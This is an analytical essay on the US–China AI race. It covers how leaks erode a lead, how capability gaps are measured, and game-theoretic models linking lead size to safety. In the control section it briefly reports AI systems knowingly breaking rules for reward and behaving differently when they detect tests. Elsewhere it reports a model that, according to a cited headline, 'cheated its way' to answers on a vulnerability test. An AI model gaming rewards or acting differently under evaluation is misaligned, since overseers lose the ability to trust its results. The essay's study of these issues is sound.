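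One reply is that leaks can't keep up with explosive progress. A comment on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that people spy and gossip at human speed, so if the leader progresses at 100 times the normal pace, ideas will not reach the rival 100 times faster. Kokotajlo made the same point in 2019, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

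This is persuasive for knowledge that people carry in their heads, but much less so for model weights, which are a file. A spy who takes two years to reach the weights still gets everything the leader has put into the model by then, including any gains from the latest month of fast progress. After the theft, the leader starts to pull away again, but from a much smaller lead.

The leader can try to keep its technology from spreading, but the measures have drawbacks. The AI Futures Project observes that if researchers are isolated on a military base without their phones, many of them will quit. Selling less abroad would reduce revenue. Forethought doubts that American companies would do so voluntarily, since they compete with each other to sell AI to the world's factories, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone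 else, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Nothing of the kind has happened yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected. His predictions about computing and energy were more accurate.

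### Why the American lead might last

The AI Futures Project accepts that secrets leak but still expects the United States to stay ahead. Its post *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both algorithms and finished weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028. China stays behind in this scenario because it has less compute, and a stolen model still needs chips to run on. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent.

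That is a ratio of five to one, but neither country puts all its chips into one project. In the scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national project, while the largest American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American project would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which explains why the scenario gives it a lead of months rather than years.

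The post also deals with China's other strengths:

- *Electricity.* China can build power stations much faster, but power is useless without chips, and the group thinks the United States will have enough of it through 2028.
- *Researchers.* China might eventually have two to four times as much talent. In a model where a thousandfold increase in talent yields a 25-fold speed-up, that hardly matters.
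- *Chip-making.* Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has managed to build. The group expects significant numbers of Chinese-made chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly.

These are good reasons to think that the United States could keep a lead, but they depend heavily on policy and timing. The group itself says that lax enforcement would let a slight American lead in 2027 shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. It also says that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s.

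The United States loosened its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that looser limits on chip exports could advance China by two to three years, several times the length of the American lead.

A lead can also last without being decisive. The United States could stay six months ahead of China for a decade and never be able to dominate it, if a six-month lead never came to matter much. The AI Futures Project says it would most like both countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly.

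### From a better model to a stronger country

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, and calls a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt among sceptics of very fast change, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

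If both countries need five years to turn a model into working weapons, a country with a six-month lead in AI still gets its weapons six months before its rival. But six months has not normally mattered much between large armed forces. The third premise therefore holds only if AI speeds up factories and armies as well as laboratories.

Hacking is the main exception, because software attacks don't need factories. It is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter militarily, but also the hardest to rely on, because an attacker can't be sure which enemy systems it has disabled until it needs them disabled.

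Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the premise. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Most of this is hardware, so it would take time to build and a rival might see it coming. Fearon's objection that a state could never test such a plan under real conditions also applies to all of it. Rendall and colleagues mention a reply to sceptics like Fearon, which is that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule it out, but a president would need to be very sure that it would work, and the comparison gives no reason to be sure.

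Forethought explores how a country could turn a lead into dominance through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Today the big economies grow roughly exponentially, so a country that is 25 percent larger than another stays 25 percent larger if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, countries could turn output into more workers, and growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought models this by making the growth rate proportional to output. In this model, by the time the larger country has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown almost fivefold, and the larger is 26 times its size.

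Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc would have to start with more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70 percent. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought admits that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

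A single company would need a larger jump. In a 2014 guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same reckoning, a company that spends 100 billion dollars would need a factor of about 100, which is not far above the factor of 64 that a six-month lead gives when capability doubles monthly. Christiano's general point about diffusion still stands, but the growth of AI budgets has made the required jump much smaller.

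### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the sceptics are wrong, and superintelligence would let its first owner overpower everyone else, racing would be extremely dangerous. They argue that favouring a race requires believing that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and know this. They do not try to show whether these premises are true, but argue that anyone who believes both should expect a danger of war, of losing control over the system, and of democracy ending in the country that wins.

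War is a danger because China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. China could steal the results, in which case the United States would gain no lasting lead. Better American security would make theft less likely, but it would also make China more likely to attack the data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, though China could also try sabotage that stops short of war.

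Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop an American superintelligence project. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

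The first of these ways out is better than they allow. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI and would become a formidable competitor once it did. A government that believes this has a consistent reason to hurry before its rival catches on. But it is probably too late for that plan now that Trump talks publicly about winning superintelligence.

An attack is also less certain than the argument implies. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. So a rival is most likely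 to react when the leader's advantage becomes believable, which is also when the leader most needs to avoid a reaction.

The trap applies only to people who think the advantage would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. For instance, someone who wants to be a year ahead to find software vulnerabilities first hasn't assumed anything that would give China a reason to start a war.

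### Whether the leader would use it and could control it

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest thing to a test of whether a leader would use its advantage. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union in those years, but it may not have been able to, so the case is weak evidence of what a country would do with a decisive advantage. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to take charge of the world. Some people would want the United States to use at least part of such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

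An American victory could leave most Americans worse off, because the people who decide might not be the ones voters have in mind. Whoever commands a system that can defeat foreign armies can probably also defeat domestic opponents, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this could be one company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. Forethought argues that a deliberate attempt to outgrow the whole world is more likely after a small group has seized power with the help of obedient AI, since Americans would probably dislike a policy of impoverishing friendly democracies to dominate them.

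Of the premises, control has the most recent evidence, and that evidence is mostly against it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a hacking incident in the summer of 2026, involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes good test results harder to trust. None of these systems is a superintelligence, and control methods may improve. But developers can't yet reliably control the systems they have built, and the premise requires reliable control over something far more capable.

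Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if capabilities rose very quickly, because a slow rise would give rivals time to copy it or interfere. But a very quick rise would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. It would therefore make the second and third premises more likely and the fifth less likely. The 33 percent from multiplying five equal chances is probably too high for anyone who doubts that control will be easy.

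A government could understand all this and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. But the 20 percent is a guess about what China will do, and China's choice depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. If an agreement that both sides could verify lowered that estimate to 5 percent, the same reasoning would lead the government to stop.

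## How a capability lead is measured

Trump did not say how he estimated the American lead over China at about a year. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's best open-weight model 93 days behind the best AI that companies sell to the public. Most other careful estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different tests and often compare different kinds of model.

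### One set of scores, three gaps

Suppose that two developers take the same test every few months. The leader scores 60 in January, 70 in April and 80 in July. The rival scores 70 in July and gains 2 points a month. In July there are three gaps between them:

- The *score gap* is 80 − 70, or 10 points.
- The *backward gap* is the time since the leader first reached the level the rival has now. The leader reached 70 in April, so the backward gap is 3 months.
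- The *forward gap* is the time the rival will need to reach the level the leader has now. The rival has 10 points to make up at 2 points a month, so the forward gap is 5 months.

Published estimates are nearly always backward gaps, because those depend only on past events, while a forward gap is partly a forecast. If the rival sped up to 5 points a month, the forward gap would fall to 2 months, but the backward gap would still be 3 months.

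A leader considering a pause needs to know the forward gap. If it stops in July and the rival continues at 2 points a month, the rival catches up in December. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That is right if "lead" means the forward gap, but the months people quote in this debate are backward gaps. If this leader relied on the backward gap, it would end its pause two months sooner than it had to. If the rival instead sped up to 5 points a month, the leader would pause for a month too long and lose its lead.

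If neither developer changes pace, the rival will reach 80 in December, five months after the leader did. So today's forward gap will equal the backward gap in December, when the rival reaches that score.

The score gap has a different problem because most tests have a maximum score. At its present pace, the leader will reach the maximum of 100 the following January, when the rival will have 82. After that the leader can't score any higher, so the rival will seem to catch up over the next nine months even if the leader's ability keeps growing as fast as before.

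### Single tests and human ratings

The simplest measure of a lead is the score gap on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) set its results beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Score gap |
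|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (high school competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, private (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |

China appears to have caught up if one quotes the mathematics result, but not if one quotes PortBench. The mathematics result is close to useless for comparing these two models, since both get nearly everything right. Old tests become useless in this way, which makes it hard to track a gap over several years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* handles this by using new tests for each period and setting the best result in each to 100. This shows how close the followers were at the time, but not how many months behind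 they were.

Another approach is to ask people which model they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer, and the site turns the wins and losses into ratings like those of chess players. Tunguz (2026) used these ratings to compare open and closed models, and found that the two groups had similar ratings for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The closed models then moved ahead in 2026.

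One of the most widely quoted figures for the American lead also comes from Arena ratings. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's work among reports that China seems to be erasing the American lead. The top models had Arena ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent lead was about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model in about 56 percent of direct comparisons.

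The percentage lead is meaningless because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the same 40-point lead would be more than 8 percent, and visitors would still choose the American model 56 percent of the time. The 56 percent is meaningful, but it measures differences that visitors notice, and someone who asks for a dinner recipe can't tell which of two models would be better at breaking into a company's network.

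### Indices that combine many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that every model has a single level of ability and every benchmark a level of difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. The formula is roughly

expected score = *σ*(*slope* × (*ability* − *difficulty*)),

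where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The models don't all have to take the same tests. As long as enough models in between overlap, Epoch can put GPT-4 from 2023 and a model from 2026 on one scale. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

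Epoch AI found that, by this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data seem to end in December 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover models from 2026.

Epoch publishes an error range for each score, and the ranges are wide enough to change the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025, has 144.6 points, with a range from about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.6 in April, so the backward gap was seven and a half months. At the top of DeepSeek's range, the first American model in Epoch's data to match it was Grok 4 in July, less than five months earlier. At the bottom it was o3-mini in January, ten months earlier. (This ignores the uncertainty in the American scores, which would widen the range further.)

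The number of months that a gap in points represents also changes. The frontier rose from 130 to 150 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or about one and a half points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap would take more than five months to close. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models in the first part of 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and only four months. If the leader speeds up, a rival can therefore be fewer months behind even though the gap in ability hasn't narrowed.

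CAISI uses a simpler version of the same idea, without the slope. The method comes from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. A gap of 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds on a typical task were about 14 times as high. To convert the gap into months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model with a score similar to DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which was released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro.

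The measured lead depends on how the evaluator weights the tests. CAISI weights five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek is nearly level in mathematics and far behind in abstract reasoning, so a user who cared only about mathematics would hardly see a gap.

CAISI also belongs to a government that wants the United States to win. In the announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation by its parent agency, NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The government's interest in the result is a good reason to check CAISI's methods, which hold up fairly well. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

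### Long tasks and raw inputs

METR, an American evaluation organisation, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times human experts on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result is in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than index points. If growth is steady, the gap between two models can also be converted into months. For example, if the leader's task length doubles every four months and the rival manages tasks a quarter as long, the rival is two doublings, or eight months, behind. Tasks that take people several days are expensive to build, so there are few that are long enough to test the best models.

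The British and American government institutes have their own long task, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on it. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Whether China had caught up on this task depends on how reliable a model has to be, and an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

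None of these measures can show what a rival will do next, so people look at inputs, and many look at the wrong ones. Qian examines the inputs that Americans often cite as Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. China has many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that the real limit is advanced chips and memory.

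Chips are easier to count than talent, and the gap between chips is much larger than the gap between models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion calculations a second when running a model, while Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion at low precision.

But a big advantage in compute does not produce an equally big advantage in ability. In Epoch's data, xAI used around 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking four months later, yet the two models' scores are less than three points apart and their error ranges overlap. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. Compute is better evidence about the future gap than about the present one, because a developer with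 few chips will struggle to keep up its pace even if it is close today.

### The newest figures

Raschka's estimate from 3 December is the most recent. He used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, and for each open-weight model he found the first publicly available proprietary model to match its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

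The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A month before Barry's analysis, the American government estimated the same model's lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

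CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model was about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. The gap was therefore smaller in cybersecurity than overall, whereas Epoch has found the opposite.

| Source | Date | Model or group that is behind | Tests | Backward gap |
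|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese and open-weight | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, American and open-weight | General | 177 days |
| Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, Chinese and open-weight | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Chinese and open-weight | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Chinese and open-weight | General | About 6 months |
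| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Chinese and open-weight | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Chinese and open-weight | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 months on average since 2023 |

The size of the lag is unclear, and so is whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which suggests a slightly growing gap. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

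One American company's lead over another is much smaller than any of these. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models are tied at 62.

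### Why the figures disagree

#### Open-weight and Chinese are different groups

Many of the figures people quote for China are for open-weight models. The two groups overlap because the best open-weight models come from China, but Amazon's Ergo is American, and Alibaba sells access to its large Qwen 4 model without releasing the weights. The distinction also affects the dates. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Raschka measures the lag to the release of the weights, which gives 95 days. China's lag should be measured to the launch instead, which would make it up to 11 days shorter.

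In the contest between states, the relevant measure is the best model each country has, whether or not anyone can download it. The open-weight figure matters more for criminals and small countries.

#### Release dates move the gap

When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. A backward gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. New releases also cause sudden changes in rankings. According to The Korea Times, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, after American companies released new models.

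Extending a trend line through such jumps can produce a badly wrong forecast. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one index and predicted that the gap would be zero on that date. On the same day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on another index from the same firm. Dborin had also averaged the lag over 18 tests and found that it was just under five months, with no sign of closing, which turned out to be a better guide.

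#### Developers can prepare for the test

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's results put the gap at eight months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests, since CAISI used several that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that are not fully public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

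This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because developers tend to report the tests on which their models do well, and questions from public tests end up in training data by accident. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well, so memory inflates scores on both sides. The public and private results suggest that it inflates the followers' scores more, so I would trust a private test over a public one.

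#### Distillation copies some abilities better than others

A developer that distils a stronger model learns most about the tasks people ask that model to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at attacking software. American models usually refuse to write attacks, so there would be few good examples to copy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.3's much better results a month later are evidence against it as a general rule.

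Distillation also makes the backward gap a poor guide to the future. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs can stay close behind for years, but it can't overtake the leader that way, and it will fall further behind if the leader finds a way to block its access. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies hide more of their models' reasoning and Chinese firms lose access to rented chips.

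#### Settings and software change the score

Evaluators choose how much computing time a model can spend on a question, and that choice determines whether Fable 5.2 leads. Prompts also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so paying customers get less help with hacking than the scores suggest.

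Even the same evaluator doesn't always get the same result. In its July report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks later, GLM-5.2 has a score of 24 percent. That difference is small compared with the gap to the leaders. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

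The tests also change. Artificial Analysis recently revised its main index, and Chinese models lost ground partly because the firm added tests on which they do worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 28 percent below Fable 5.2 on the revised index but only 8 percent below it on the index Raschka used, which is another reason not to quote a lead as a percentage.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Public comparisons can understate a lead because they leave out models that companies restrict or keep to themselves. CAISI had access to one restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview, but only 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison.

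Somebody outside the company could at least test Mythos Preview, but no index of public models includes the model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. Chinese companies also hold back capabilities. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the cuts. An outsider who tested only the released model would underestimate what Moonshot can build.

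The public gap is therefore the true gap only if both sides hold their models back for equally long. Suppose that the leader reaches some level in its laboratory in January and releases the model in May, and that the rival reaches the same level in July and releases in August. The public gap is 3 months, from May to August. The gap between the laboratories is 6 months, from January to July. The general rule is:

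laboratory gap = public gap + leader's delay − rival's delay.

Outsiders can measure only the first term on the right. American companies have probably delayed releases longer, because their models are more dangerous and they restrict them more, so the American lead is probably larger than the public figures show. But an open-weight developer waiting for a good moment to release could hide a delay just as easily. The laboratory gap matters most if AI speeds up AI research, because a company can use a model to develop its successor long before selling it, and rivals who can't see that model have to guess how much they can slow down without falling too far behind.

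Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better, and a company can report it without releasing the model. But a base model has not yet gone through post-training, the later stages of training that now contribute much to a finished model's abilities. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Two companies whose base models have equal perplexity could therefore have very different products. A fair comparison would also require them to use the same texts and let somebody check the results.

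### What a government could rely on

The evidence is good enough to say that the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that the public gap is a matter of months. Arena ratings, private tests, public tests and government evaluations all give the same order. These figures can support a policy that makes sense for any lead between three and ten months, but not one that makes sense at six months and fails at four. Two competent evaluators differed by about two months over GLM-5.3, and the month between their reports could explain some of that difference, but not all of it.

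Anthropic's goal is for the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months. Every 2026 estimate except Trump's is well below 12 months, so the United States has almost certainly not reached the goal by any public measure. If the country's lead grew to between 10 and 14 months, though, nobody could say with confidence whether it met the goal.

Governments can measure particular dangers much better than they can measure leads. The British and American institutes don't need to know who is ahead to establish whether a model anyone can download can break into a weakly defended network. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A software company that reads this knows it has to ship fixes faster.

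The lag of open-weight models is also useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that within five months a model anyone could download had hacking ability like Mythos Preview's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning people about free competitors, but it is on record that Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times reports that in their tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. Together with the British estimate of 4 to 7 months, these findings give defenders a reasonable idea of how long they have between a laboratory's first dangerous model and one that anybody can run. This forecast is based on a handful of cases, but defenders can plan for the short end of the range.

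The lead that a country could safely use up by pausing is much harder to measure. It is a future gap between unreleased models, so it depends on what companies are hiding, how many chips the follower will get and how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Inspectors with access to the laboratories could assess the hidden models, at least on their own side, but they couldn't know next year's export rules, which will affect the follower's chip supply.

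Policymakers would also need to know how large a lead they wanted. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and none of them had a clear answer. Qian thinks that without one, people worried about China focus on whatever it seems to be good at, such as electricity or open-weight models, and no measured lead ever feels large enough.

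## What formal models say about lead size and safety

The people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead could not say how big it should be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already worked out an answer for a very simple race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, the leader can be fully careful once its lead is as large as its rival's wish to beat it, measured on the same scale. Economists and political scientists have since built models that include luck, secrecy and the chance to slow down, and in some of them a larger lead makes the race more dangerous.

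### The gap divided by enmity

In the 2013 model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

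Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can still win by being less careful, but it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. So it has two options:

- win the race, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ;
- let the leader win, for a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*.

The rival lets the leader win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses the highest level that satisfies this condition:

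winner's safety = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The rival could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. But it has no reason to do so, because it also gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the rival could win with a safety of almost 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get from losing.

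| Gap | Winner's safety at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving enmity, until safety reaches 1, after which a larger lead adds nothing. So in this model a bigger lead can let the United States be more careful, as some argue, but making a Chinese success less frightening to the United States, or an American one less frightening to China, could have the same effect.

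The result in the top row is hard to believe. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, even if they barely mind losing to each other. In the model, the slightest edge guarantees a win, so each team keeps cutting its precautions below the other's until neither has any left.

The gap is also measured in units of safety, so a gap of 0.3 means the rival could draw level by giving up 30 percent of full safety. If full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, that gap is a three-month lead, and at an enmity of 1 the leader would need a ten-month lead to take them. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so nobody can put the measured American lead into the formula.

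Enmity depends on the prize as well as on how much the competitors dislike each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the competing firms to give away part of any enormous profits. If they pledge half, and consider a rival's donations to good causes only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula reduces an enmity of 1 to the equivalent of 0.56. With a gap of 0.3, the winner's safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.54. Without the pledge, the leader would need a lead 80 percent larger to be that careful.

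### When it is dangerous to know who is ahead

The formula applies only if both teams know the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no one's. In their formulas, danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, but knowing everyone's can be either safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. They say this in the body of the paper, but they summarize the result more strongly, saying that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

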